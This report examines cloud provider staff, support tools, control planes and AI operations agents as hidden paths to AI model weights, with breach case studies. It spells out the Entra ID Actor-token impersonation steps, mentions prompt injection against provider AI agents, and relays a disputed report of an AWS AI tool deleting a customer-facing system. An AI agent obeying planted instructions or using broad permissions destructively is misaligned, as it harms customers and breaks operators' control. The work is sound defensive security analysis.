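# Cloud provider staff and support access as hidden nodes in access graphs for AI model weights

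## What is an access graph for model weights, and why does it leave out the cloud provider?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a readable copy can run the model, so developers have strong reasons to keep the weights secret. But many developers store and use them on machines that another company operates. That company, called the compute partner or provider, is often a large cloud business such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure.

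Security teams can draw an access graph to work out who could reach a model's weights. Its nodes are identities, systems and data, and each edge shows that one node can act on or become another. Teams build the graph from the permission records of the developer's own cloud account, which cover the developer's people and programs but not the cloud provider's engineers, its support tools or the administrative systems that keep the cloud running. A hidden node is a person or system that can affect the weights but appears in no permission record the customer can read.

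### Weights and where the copies are

The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, focused on the weights because they are the product of all the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power (a reported $78 million for GPT-4 alone) that go into training. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from them, and enough hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block.

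A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. During training, the software regularly saves snapshots of them, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a complete model, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished product. In storage, these files are normally encrypted with a key held by a key management service (KMS), and they can also be encrypted as they cross the network. But the weights must be decrypted before the model can run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that running a model means multiplying its weights by its inputs, which requires the actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow at this scale. On an ordinary server, plaintext weights therefore pass through the host machine's main memory and into the memory of the accelerators,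 the specialised chips that do the multiplying.

Backups and forgotten duplicates also belong on the list. RAND treats less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one doesn't have to get past the protections on the original.

How well model weights must be protected depends on the attacker, and RAND defines five security levels by the attacks each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic attempts by professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders such as company employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions such as intelligence agencies, and SL5 most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) still adopts the term and starts with the requirements that must be planned years ahead, such as those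 for buildings and hardware.

### How permission records become a graph

In a cloud account, an identity is a user or program that can sign in. A role is a set of permissions that an identity can take on temporarily, and a policy is a document that allows or denies particular actions on particular resources.

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* divides the actions into two groups. The control plane consists of the administrative interfaces that create, describe, change, delete and list resources, for instance by launching a server or creating a storage bucket. The data plane does the service's actual job, such as reading and writing the objects in the bucket. Either kind of action can let weights out, because someone can download a checkpoint through the data plane or use the control plane to rewrite the bucket's policy so that somebody else can download it.

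The simplest graphs contain only identities. *Principal Mapper*, an open-source tool, treats the users and roles of an AWS account as nodes. Palo Alto Networks' *IAM-Deescalate helps mitigate privilege escalation risk in AWS* explains that an edge from A to B means A "can authenticate as" B. Following these edges reveals users who cannot read a file themselves but can authenticate as a user or role that can. *AWSHound* (2026), a newer collector from SpecterOps, a security firm that specialises in attack paths, adds resources such as servers, buckets and keys as nodes, and each edge represents a specific action that one node can take on another. The collector reads an account's configuration, works out offline which permissions remain allowed under all the applicable policies, and draws edges only for those.

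In this invented example, a developer has a single AWS account with six relevant nodes: an engineer, a deployment role, an inference server, the server's own role, a bucket of encrypted weights, and the key that decrypts them. Each edge follows the rules that SpecterOps implements.

- Engineer → deployment role. Taking on a role requires agreement from both ends, even inside one account: the engineer's policy must allow it, and the role's trust policy must admit her.
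- Deployment role → server. The role may send commands to the server through an AWS management tool, which amounts to running code there. Only the role's own permissions count.
- Server → server role. Code on the server can pick up the credentials of the role attached to it.
- Server role → bucket. Within one account, either the role's policy or the bucket's policy can grant the read. For a caller from another account, both have to.
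- Server role → key. Here the key's own policy governs. It can grant decryption directly or leave the decision to the account's ordinary policies, and failing both, a separate grant on the key can authorise it.

The engineer's own policy contains one unremarkable permission, to take on the deployment role, and makes no mention of weights. Yet three hops bring her to the server role, and from there she can read the bucket and use the key. Write x ⇝ y when some chain of edges leads from x to y. Anyone who can take readable weights out of storage by this route must then belong to

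{x : x ⇝ bucket} ∩ {x : x ⇝ key}.

In the example, both sets contain the same four nodes: the engineer, the deployment role, the server and the server's role. If the server's role loses its permission to decrypt, the intersection is empty, although all four nodes can still reach the bucket.

The formula leaves out anyone who can run sufficiently privileged commands on the server while the model is running. The server then has plaintext weights in its memory, so that person needs neither the bucket nor the key. A graph of who can reach the weights should therefore mark the server as a destination as well as an intermediate node.

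Real graphs are much bigger. SpecterOps reports that a run over an organisation with more than 500 accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. Some paths in these graphs are only hypothetical, because some permissions depend on conditions that exist only at the moment of a request, such as the caller's network address, and SpecterOps's tool keeps those edges unless it can rule them out. The graphs also miss some real access. The tool currently draws no edge when a key's policy admits someone from a different account, and it skips storage buckets unless the user turns them on, so a default run on the example account would leave out the weight bucket. These gaps are in the customer's own part of the graph, and the customer can fix them with effort.

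### Why the provider is missing

The provider is missing for a different reason, which better policy evaluation would not fix. The identity part of an AWS graph comes from a single query. According to AWS's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails*, this query returns the users, groups, roles and policies "in your AWS account". An AWS support engineer is not a user in the customer's account. She presumably signs in through Amazon's own identity system, under policies that Amazon writes, and the customer's query does not cover that system.

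A careful customer can draw a node for a provider's service. AWS's sample response, for example, includes a role whose trust policy admits ec2.amazonaws.com, the service that runs virtual servers. But the customer's graph can't show who at AWS can change the service's code, log in to the machines underneath it or approve an exception to the usual rules, because that information is in Amazon's records. An AWS employee would appear as an individual only if the customer had let her in by name, for example through a trust policy that admits an outside account.

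The provider also has some kinds of access that the customer's permissions don't cover. The software that hosts a virtual server runs beneath it, and a technician in the data hall can physically reach the machine. Neither needs to call an interface governed by the customer's policies, so a tool like AWSHound has nothing to evaluate. The provider also enforces those policies. When the server role requests access to the bucket, AWS's software checks the rules and allows or denies the request. Every edge in the graph, and every missing edge, therefore depends on this software working as documented and on nobody having tampered with it.

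Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that a provider can bar its operators from the data plane, so that they cannot connect to a customer's server, and still have administrative interfaces in the control plane through which someone could duplicate the server or change its security policy. A provider may or may not restrict those interfaces as well.

The customer's graph is the same whether the provider has locked out all its staff or left a support tool with full control of every host, so a developer who finds no path from a provider employee to the weights has learned nothing about whether one exists. None of this is evidence that anyone at AWS can read a customer's weights.

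### Renting machines and handing over the model

How much of the graph is hidden depends on the hosting arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two types. In rented infrastructure, the provider supplies virtual machines, accelerators, storage and key management, and the developer builds its own service on top. In a managed model service, which they call "inference-as-a-service", the provider runs the model and sells access to it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are examples.

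A developer that rents infrastructure owns the account and can query every role, bucket policy and key policy in it, so it could draw the six-node graph above. The hidden nodes are outside that graph, in the host machines and the provider's control plane. AWS's published division of responsibility follows the same line, with AWS protecting the infrastructure and the customer looking after its content and the configuration of the services it uses.

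With Bedrock, AWS also owns the account that holds the model. AWS's *Data protection* describes a "Model Deployment Account", one for each model supplier in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the suppliers have no access to them. After a supplier delivers a model, Bedrock makes a deep copy of the supplier's "inference and training software" into the accounts. AWS does not mention weights in that sentence, but a model cannot answer prompts without them, so the copies must include them or come with them. A model on sale in several regions may well have several such copies. The bucket, the key, the server and all the roles belong to AWS, so the developer can draw the edge along which it delivered the model but almost nothing beyond it.

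This design is meant to protect the people using the model. AWS points out that because suppliers cannot enter the accounts, they cannot see Bedrock's logs or users' prompts and completions. On Bedrock, these users are the customers, and their prompts and completions are the customer data. When a developer rents infrastructure, it is the customer, and its weights are part of the content it has placed in its account. A provider's promise about "customer data" can therefore cover the weights on rented infrastructure without covering them on Bedrock. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes Bedrock as using a "zero operator access" model, but the exceptions it introduces concern when AWS may store or review a model's inputs and outputs, so a developer has to ask separately about its weights.

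One developer can be in both positions at the same provider. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's data centres and chips, and that Amazon also sells Claude through Bedrock. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. AWS's description of deployment accounts applies only to Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft may divide ownership differently.

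### Who hosts whose weights in 2026

The most detailed public example comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before a planned stock-market listing. Anthropic had called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" in April, and it has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Its minimum commitments through 2033 rose to $121.3 billion for Google and $47.2 billion for Microsoft in the amended prospectus of November 10, according to TNOnline's comparison of the two versions, *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

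Anthropic also has computing agreements with companies other than the three big cloud providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus on agreements with SpaceXAI for computing on Nvidia chips, worth up to $120.5 billion and extending into 2029. One deal from May gave Anthropic the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with roughly 220,000 of those chips, according to ITPro's *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*. Akamai is another partner, and ITPro also mentions reports of a $45 billion contract with Nscale. Commitments to Lambda, another infrastructure company, total $41.3 billion, but either side may cancel the largest contract, worth $34.9 billion, because Lambda failed to secure a site in time. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026),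 which draws on a leaked copy of the filing, reports that Anthropic is also leasing data centres of its own and working with third-party operators.

A spending commitment does not prove that weights are at a given site. Claude is explicitly reported to train and run at Amazon. It is safe to infer that weights are also on Google's chips and at Colossus 1, because Anthropic would have little use for that many accelerators without a model loaded on them. Akamai's contract is for work on ordinary processors, some of which may never use the weights. Part of Lambda's capacity has not been built, so that part holds no weights yet.

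Several of these hosts also compete with Anthropic. The prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, calls the big cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and xAI, which hosts Colossus 1, develops large models itself. Each host has its own staff and administrative systems, so Anthropic would have to ask each one separately who can reach the machines.

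## Which people and systems at a provider could reach the weights?

A provider's staff differ greatly in their access to a model's weights. A storage engineer may handle encrypted checkpoints without ever having the key, and an engineer who works on the key service may have no way to fetch a checkpoint. An engineer who can read the memory of a running inference server can get the weights from there, without the key or the checkpoint.

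Let C be the people and systems at the provider that can copy the encrypted weights, K those that can have the key service decrypt them, and M those that can read the server's memory. Anyone who can obtain readable weights alone belongs to

(C ∩ K) ∪ M.

Two people can do it together if one belongs to C and the other to K, even when nobody belongs to both. Splitting the jobs therefore protects well against one dishonest engineer, but much less well against a manager who directs both teams.

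The table lists the provider-side nodes and what each could access if the provider's restrictions failed or the provider set them aside. Listing a route does not imply that staff have used it.

| Node | State of the weights it could touch | Preconditions | What the customer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support engineers and diagnostic tools | Usually none; plaintext if the customer sends a memory dump | An open support ticket | The ticket; on AWS, use of the support role in the audit log |
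| On-call storage engineers | Encrypted at rest | A temporary grant, usually with a colleague's approval | An access log, if the service supports one |
| On-call compute engineers | Plaintext in memory | A host machine that permits logins or memory reads | Little or nothing from inside the virtual server |
| On-call key-service engineers | The key, by using it in place | Several people acting together, or altered key-service software | Ordinary decryptions in the audit log; possibly not a bypass |
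| Control-plane automation | Encrypted copies, and the settings that protect the key and the server | An internal identity with the right permission | An audit entry for some actions |
| Pipeline for hypervisor, firmware and agent updates | All three states | An approved code change, or a compromised reviewer, build system or supplier | Usually nothing |
| Data-hall technicians | Encrypted disks; plaintext in memory that the hardware does not encrypt | Entry to the hall and access to the right machine | At most, a hardware fault or restart |
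| Contractors and subprocessors | Whatever their job touches | A contract and the privileges for that job | A company name on a published list |
| Fraud and abuse reviewers | Possibly plaintext in memory | A security, fraud or abuse alert | Possibly a notice or access log |
| Executives | None directly; all three through staff | Staff who comply, or authority to grant exceptions | Nothing, unless the provider discloses it |
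| Legal orders | Whatever the provider is able to produce | A valid order | A notice, unless the law forbids one |
| AI operations agents | Whatever their permissions cover | A task, and human approval at lower levels of autonomy | Nothing that separates them from other provider systems |

### Support and on-call engineers

AWS says that its support staff have no access to customer data. They work through dedicated roles that have documented permissions and that each customer can disable. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records every use of these roles. Support is therefore one of the few provider-side nodes that a developer can include in its own access graph, and even remove.

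At Google Cloud, support tickets are the most common reason staff request access to customer data. The employee must have a direct link to the ticket, and a closed ticket no longer justifies access. Google Cloud limits customer-care staff to low-sensitivity data, such as the name of a bucket that the customer can no longer open. Engineers who work on more complex faults may need greater privileges.

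Diagnostic files can also expose weights. A memory dump from an inference server would contain whatever part of the weights was loaded at the time. If a developer attached the dump to a support ticket, the provider would receive those weights in plaintext without any of its staff using special privileges.

On-call engineers have stronger tools because they must restore a service when it fails. During an outage, Google Cloud staff can use tools that read customer data directly, without the customer's approval. The tools log the access and the engineer's justification, and the engineer still can't bypass the resource's access list.

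Such a tool gives a storage team access to the encrypted checkpoints. It might also give access to the decrypted checkpoints if the storage service can request the key, as it must when it decrypts files on the customer's behalf. AWS has a safeguard for this case called Forward Access Sessions, which requires a service to prove cryptographically that the customer authorised an operation before it can use the customer's key. AWS also says its operators have no technical means of reading customer data in several services, including its key service and its virtual servers. It does not name S3, the storage service where a developer on AWS would probably keep its checkpoints, but it does not present the list as complete.

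The compute team matters most because it maintains the machines that hold the plaintext weights. AWS runs its virtual servers on hardware and software called the Nitro System, and says that no person or system can log in to Nitro hosts or read the virtual servers' memory. At Google, most staff cannot open a shell, or command line, on production machines, but a few low-level infrastructure teams can if a colleague approves, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*. Someone with a shell could change how a running task behaves or take its credentials. The document covers production machines in general and does not specifically discuss those that host customers' accelerators.

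AWS says that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export a key in plaintext, even during disaster recovery. It also requires several employees with different roles to administer the hardware that holds the keys. But a thief does not need to take the key if he can get the key service to decrypt the weights for him. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that a provider has physical and network access to its own key service and could bypass the service's policies to do this. AWS describes what its staff can do with the service as built, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the whole company, which could rebuild the service, as a possible adversary.

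### Administrative systems and software updates

Much of the control plane is software that directs other software. At Google, each job runs under an identity that it uses to call other services, and several jobs may share an identity. According to Google Cloud, members of the "production role" behind a service can read, change or delete the data the role owns and run code with its authority. An engineer can therefore act on data by taking on a role, just as in a developer's own access graph.

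AWS has published a detailed account of staff access to EKS, its managed service for Kubernetes, a system that distributes work across many machines. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, staff manage the service's control plane through restricted interfaces that permit only pre-approved actions. Several people must review and approve any change to these interfaces. Customers who turn on audit logs can see what AWS staff do through their cluster's interface.

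NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy that AWS hired, assessed eight claims about this design and found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise them. This is better evidence than AWS's word alone, but NCC Group reviewed only the architecture. Its review covers the Kubernetes control plane, not the separate AWS interfaces that copy disks or edit key policies.

Provider staff write and update the software that enforces all these restrictions. The most sensitive pieces are the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual servers, and the hardware's firmware. Anyone who can get a change accepted into either could remove the barrier that keeps operators out of memory.

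Google's defence is Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that production software comes from code a colleague has reviewed. Google Cloud applies it to most production workloads. Some workloads, such as experiments that use no sensitive data, always run without it. Google tries to keep workloads of different sensitivity on separate machines.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list the provider's suppliers as a risk, since an attacker might alter a vendor's source code or tamper with hardware before delivery. Each supplier of a hypervisor component or security chip is therefore another node behind the provider in the access graph.

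A management agent, a program that the provider installs inside a customer's virtual server, creates a shorter route to the weights. Anyone who can update the agent can run code on the same server as the plaintext weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving such programs out, and a developer that controls its own server images can often do so without the provider's help.

### Technicians and outside companies

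Technicians can touch the machines, but providers try to keep them from logging in. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* states that data-centre personnel have no "logical access" to its online services, so other teams administer the systems remotely. AWS requires each request for entry to specify a layer of the data centre, and approves it only for a limited time. AWS also destroys or wipes storage media before they leave the building. Google uses six layers of physical controls and requires technicians to have a valid reason for working on a machine before they can access it.

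Someone who steals a disk gets encrypted weights, which they can't use unless they later obtain the key or break the encryption. Physical attacks on memory are the greater concern. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list them among the flaws that could defeat even specially isolated servers.

Not everyone with access works for the provider. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that AWS admits both employees and contractors to its data centres if they have a legitimate business need. Outside firms may also supply customer support. Google Cloud assesses the security of its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf, and publishes a list of them. A developer can use the list to see which firms to ask about, but a firm's name doesn't show which of its employees have which privileges.

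Background checks reduce the risk from individuals. AWS's *Mitigating Unauthorized Access to Data* describes checks on all employees where the law permits, with stricter checks depending on an employee's position and level of access. Since the statement refers to employees, a developer would have to ask AWS what it requires of contractors.

### Executives and legal compulsion

An executive can affect the weights without a login by ordering a change to the software, approving an exception to a policy or excusing an employee who broke one. Whether such executives count as insiders under developers' security commitments is a separate dispute.

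AWS says its checks and balances prevent any "individual or group" from subverting important security controls. Separate teams run the systems that grant access and those that monitor it. An executive who tried to subvert the controls would therefore need cooperation from both, and the attempt should leave records in several places. But AWS keeps those records and employs the people who approve and monitor access. It sends summaries of operator activity to managers and leadership as well as to its independent security organisation, so some reviewers could also grant exceptions.

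A government can legally compel a provider to disclose data. The main US statute for stored data is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress amended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act. With valid legal process, authorities can require a covered provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer.

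AWS prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely, even for maintenance, except at the customer's request, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law. At Google Cloud, only the legal team can issue a legal justification for access. The team checks each legal request against the law and Google's policies, notifies the customer when the law permits, and considers objections to disclosure. Google describes such requests as rare.

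An order can compel a provider to use an existing technical path to the weights, but it does not create one. A provider that can fetch only encrypted files can hand over only those, and the CLOUD Act does not require it to be able to decrypt them. AWS similarly argues that its operator-free services protect data from "even coerced disclosure". The CLOUD Act does not address the harder case of an order to write new software that would open a path.

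The provider can invoke the fraud and abuse exception on its own. In Google Cloud's example, an automated detector finds bitcoin mining on a customer's virtual machine, and Google investigates, confirms that malware is responsible and removes it. To remove it, Google must have some way to change what runs on the machine. Google also calls these reviews rare, but a large training job that triggered a false alarm would give staff a legitimate reason to look.

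### How providers limit standing privilege

Standing privilege is access that an employee keeps even when she doesn't need it. Under Microsoft's policy of "zero standing access", engineers have no access to customer content and no privileged access to production by default. To get an account on a service team, an engineer must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval. She must repeat the training every year and the screening every two years, or she loses her eligibility.

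The account only lets her ask for access. She requests the privileges a task needs through an internal tool called Lockbox, which rejects anything outside her role and sends the rest to a reviewer. Approved access expires automatically. This is called just-in-time access. If the request involves customer content, a customer who uses the optional Customer Lockbox makes the final decision. The engineer must also work from a locked-down computer with restricted software and USB ports. The latest audit Microsoft lists for these controls is from August 2024.

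Google's equivalent is "access on demand". An eligible employee gives a business justification and, once a colleague approves, joins the production role for a limited time, typically less than a day. Google Cloud also tries to make this access unnecessary with "safe proxies", tools that run only a fixed set of commands and require a second person for the risky ones. AWS describes much the same approach without using Microsoft's phrase. Its staff receive short-lived credentials for the time they need them, and sensitive operations require approval from several people. AWS has no shared team accounts, so it can trace each action to an individual.

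Just-in-time access reduces how many people have access at any moment, but everyone eligible for it still belongs in the graph. Suppose 200 engineers are eligible for a role and each holds it 1% of the time. On average, two hold it at once, but the graph still needs an edge from each of the 200 to the role, conditional on a colleague's approval. The administrators of the approval tool also need an edge, since they could presumably change its rules.

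It is not entirely clear how strictly Google requires the second approval. Google Cloud states that staff cannot access customer data without it, but later lists it as a condition that applies "if required by the tools". Elsewhere, Google Cloud calls access by a single person "extremely difficult". Google Cloud deliberately makes at least one exception, letting one person open a shell alone when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. It keeps the credentials for this offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. The exception is reasonable, because a provider that could never recover from a lockout would also be unsafe, but it adds an edge to the access graph that one person can use alone.

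Smaller or newer hosts need the same kinds of staff to keep machines running. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after an outage at its Memphis data centre on September 3, 2026. The policies of Microsoft, AWS and Google don't cover who can log in to the machines that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1.

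### AI agents in provider operations

Providers now also use AI agents to investigate and fix faults in their own services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, an agent that handles incidents and can take corrective action through a separate control system called Actus. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) Google grades autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the agent manages an entire incident. At level 2, a person must approve the plan before the agent acts, while at level 3 the agent can act without approval in specific, well-defined situations.

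Google's rules forbid agents to use their developers' standing credentials. Each agent must have its own identity and receive only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues' example actions, such as diverting traffic or rolling back a release, change a service without reading customers' files. In another Google example, an engineer approves a restart proposed by the company's Gemini model. Google Cloud considers this human check important "at the moment" and expects it to change as confidence in the agents grows.

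Microsoft reported in March 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,300 Azure SRE Agents across its own services and that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. It has connected the agents to code repositories, monitoring data and incident-management systems. The deployment and incident figures show that the agents do operational work, but not that any can reach customer content.

In December 2025, a disruption at AWS affected a cost-reporting service in one region, but not storage or computing. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval. Amazon disputes that AI caused the disruption and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem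 with any tool. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that at least some production access had not required it before.

The access graph should show an AI agent as its own node, separate from the engineer who starts it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list prompt injection among the risks, meaning that someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. An agent that reads support tickets or customer logs could then follow instructions from people who have no account at the provider, which would give its node unusual incoming edges. The damage those people could do would depend on the agent's permissions.

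## Have provider staff, support tools or control planes been misused or breached?

Provider employees have read users' private data, and outsiders have broken into support systems and used them to reach customers. A limited news search found no public case of provider staff stealing model weights. The six cases below therefore involve other kinds of data, and two occurred at companies that supply sign-in and remote-support software rather than computing. All six are relevant to weights because compute partners depend on the same kinds of people, tools and credentials.

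### Insiders who misused their access

In September 2010, Google confirmed that it had fired David Barksdale, an engineer whose job maintaining and troubleshooting its sites required powerful access. He allegedly looked at the accounts of four teenagers he had met through a Seattle technology group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. Google declined to confirm the details, which come mostly from the website Gawker.

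The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reports that Google dismissed the engineer after parents and children complained. If that is right, the victims noticed the snooping before anyone reviewing Google's logs did. Google promised to spend much more time auditing those logs. But Bill Coughran, its senior vice president of engineering, said a limited number of people would always need access to the systems to run them.

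A Gmail user has no permission records to examine. A business customer with a complete access graph would not have found Barksdale in it either, because his privileges came from Google's internal systems. The case is 16 years old, and Google has since described much tighter controls, including access that expires within a day, so Barksdale's conduct is weak evidence of how easily an engineer could do the same now.

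Linwei Ding, another Google software engineer, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company between May 2022 and April 2023 and, prosecutors said, uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced four counts of trade-secret theft against him in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A jury convicted him in January 2026, by which time he faced seven such counts and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice says the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

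Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and details of the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models. Help Net Security does not list model weights among the stolen material. The documents belonged to Google, so no customer's access graph would have included them.

Ding's case is more relevant than Barksdale's because it concerns the machines that models run on, but it is weak evidence about weights. Two thousand pages is a small upload, and an employee would find it harder to move terabytes of weights unnoticed. Still, Ding copied files for about eleven months and stayed employed at Google for at least seven more months.

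### Outsiders who came in through support tools

Okta runs sign-in systems for other companies. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder had access to its customer support case system. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the intrusion to a service account, a login meant for software, that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's password was saved in that profile. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

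The intruder opened files from 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Some were recordings of browser traffic, which can help support staff diagnose a fault. The recordings contained session tokens, which keep a user signed in. Anyone who copies a valid token can act as that user without a password. The intruder used the tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, followed by the security firm BeyondTrust on October 2 and a third customer on October 12. Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they searched the logs for people opening support cases, while the intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which the system logged as a different type of event. On October 16, they identified the service account using a network address from BeyondTrust, and disabled it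 the next day. Okta then blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops, added monitoring, and released an option that makes administrators sign in again if their network changes.

A customer's access graph could have shown what a stolen session could do inside the customer's Okta account, but it would not have shown that Okta's support system held a usable copy of that session. The customer could have added this edge by hand, because its staff had uploaded the file. A developer that attaches a memory dump to a support ticket creates the same kind of edge.

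A year later, intruders breached BeyondTrust itself. The company sells software with which support staff control other people's computers remotely. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) gives BeyondTrust's account of how the intruders got in, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) described the end of the route in a letter to the Senate. Put together, the path was:

flaw in another company's application → asset in a BeyondTrust AWS account → infrastructure key → second AWS account → customers' support systems → Treasury workstations.

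The key let the intruders reset passwords on the support systems of 17 customers. At Treasury, they took control of some workstations and read unclassified documents on them. Two people with knowledge of the breach told Fortune (2025) that the intruders appeared to have taken whatever they found on the hard drives. Treasury attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state.

This time the supplier noticed first, when BeyondTrust saw unusual activity at one customer on December 2, 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Three days later it found that the intruders had reached several customers, and it suspended the affected systems and revoked the key. It informed Treasury on December 8. Treasury's letter says the compromised service had gone offline and there was no evidence of continued access.

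Treasury could have included the last edge of that path in an access graph, because it knew the support software could control its workstations. It could not see the earlier edges, which ran through BeyondTrust's accounts and another supplier's code. A provider's management agent on an inference server creates a similar last edge. The developer can see that the agent is there, but not how many people and systems could take it over.

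### Internal credentials that worked on every customer

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity system for organisations, and each customer has a separate directory in it, called a tenant. In July 2025, a security researcher found that he could act as any user in almost any tenant. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explains that the flaw arose because Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials called Actor tokens to act on users' behalf when communicating with one another, and an old administrative interface, the Azure AD Graph, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from.

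The attack took only a few steps:

1. Request an Actor token in a tenant the attacker controls.
2. Wrap it in a second, unsigned token that names the victim's tenant and one of its users. Tenant identifiers are public. User identifiers are assigned in sequence, so an attacker could find a valid one by trial in minutes to hours.
3. Send the result to the old interface and ask for a list of the tenant's Global Administrators, who hold its most powerful role.
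4. Make another unsigned token from the same Actor token, this time naming one of those administrators.

A Global Administrator can grant himself rights over the organisation's Azure subscriptions, which contain its servers, storage and keys. If a developer kept encrypted checkpoints and their key in such a subscription, an attacker could probably have given himself access to both. Mollema tested the steps only in his own tenants. He thinks Microsoft's separate national clouds, which use different signing keys, were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud.

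Customers could do nothing to block the attack. The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, which organisations use to restrict sign-ins, and nobody could revoke a token during its 24-hour life. Reading a victim's directory left no record in the victim's logs. Changes were usually logged, but the log entries attributed them to a real administrator. The only unusual detail was the name of a Microsoft service, such as Exchange, beside the administrator's address.

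Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of Mollema's report on July 14. In August it stopped customers' tenants from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft says it found no abuse in its internal telemetry. This is some reassurance, but customers cannot check it because they have no equivalent records. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

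According to Mollema, Microsoft's own services could still use the tokens after the August change, and Microsoft had not disclosed how many still relied on them, though it had said it was removing such practices. Any service that still relied on the tokens could impersonate users within a tenant, so a developer on Azure would need to ask whether such services remain.

A tool that reads permissions could not have found this route, because nothing in the victim's account was misconfigured. But it could have predicted the damage. If a developer assumes that someone will become its Global Administrator, its access graph shows everything that person could reach.

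The flaw Mollema discovered has no known victims, but intruders have exploited provider-side credentials. In 2023, the Chinese group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email.

### Engineers who worked through someone else's login

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers all over the world. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had reconciled the two for nearly a decade by having "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, type in commands on behalf of foreign engineers, some of them in China.

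An engineer in China would pick up a support ticket, meet an escort on a Microsoft Teams call and send commands, which the escort pasted into the federal cloud. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China each month. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. One job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as desirable. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

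Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and called the remaining risk minimal. The statement about direct access is narrowly accurate because the engineer did not log in to the customer's system, but her commands still ran there. Providers rely heavily on a second person's approval to control their own staff, which gives little protection if that person doesn't understand the request.

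Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer misused the arrangement. The Pentagon opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether any of the China-based employees had compromised national security, and it later told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether it had found anything. The case is therefore evidence that exposure can go unnoticed for a long time, but not evidence of a breach.

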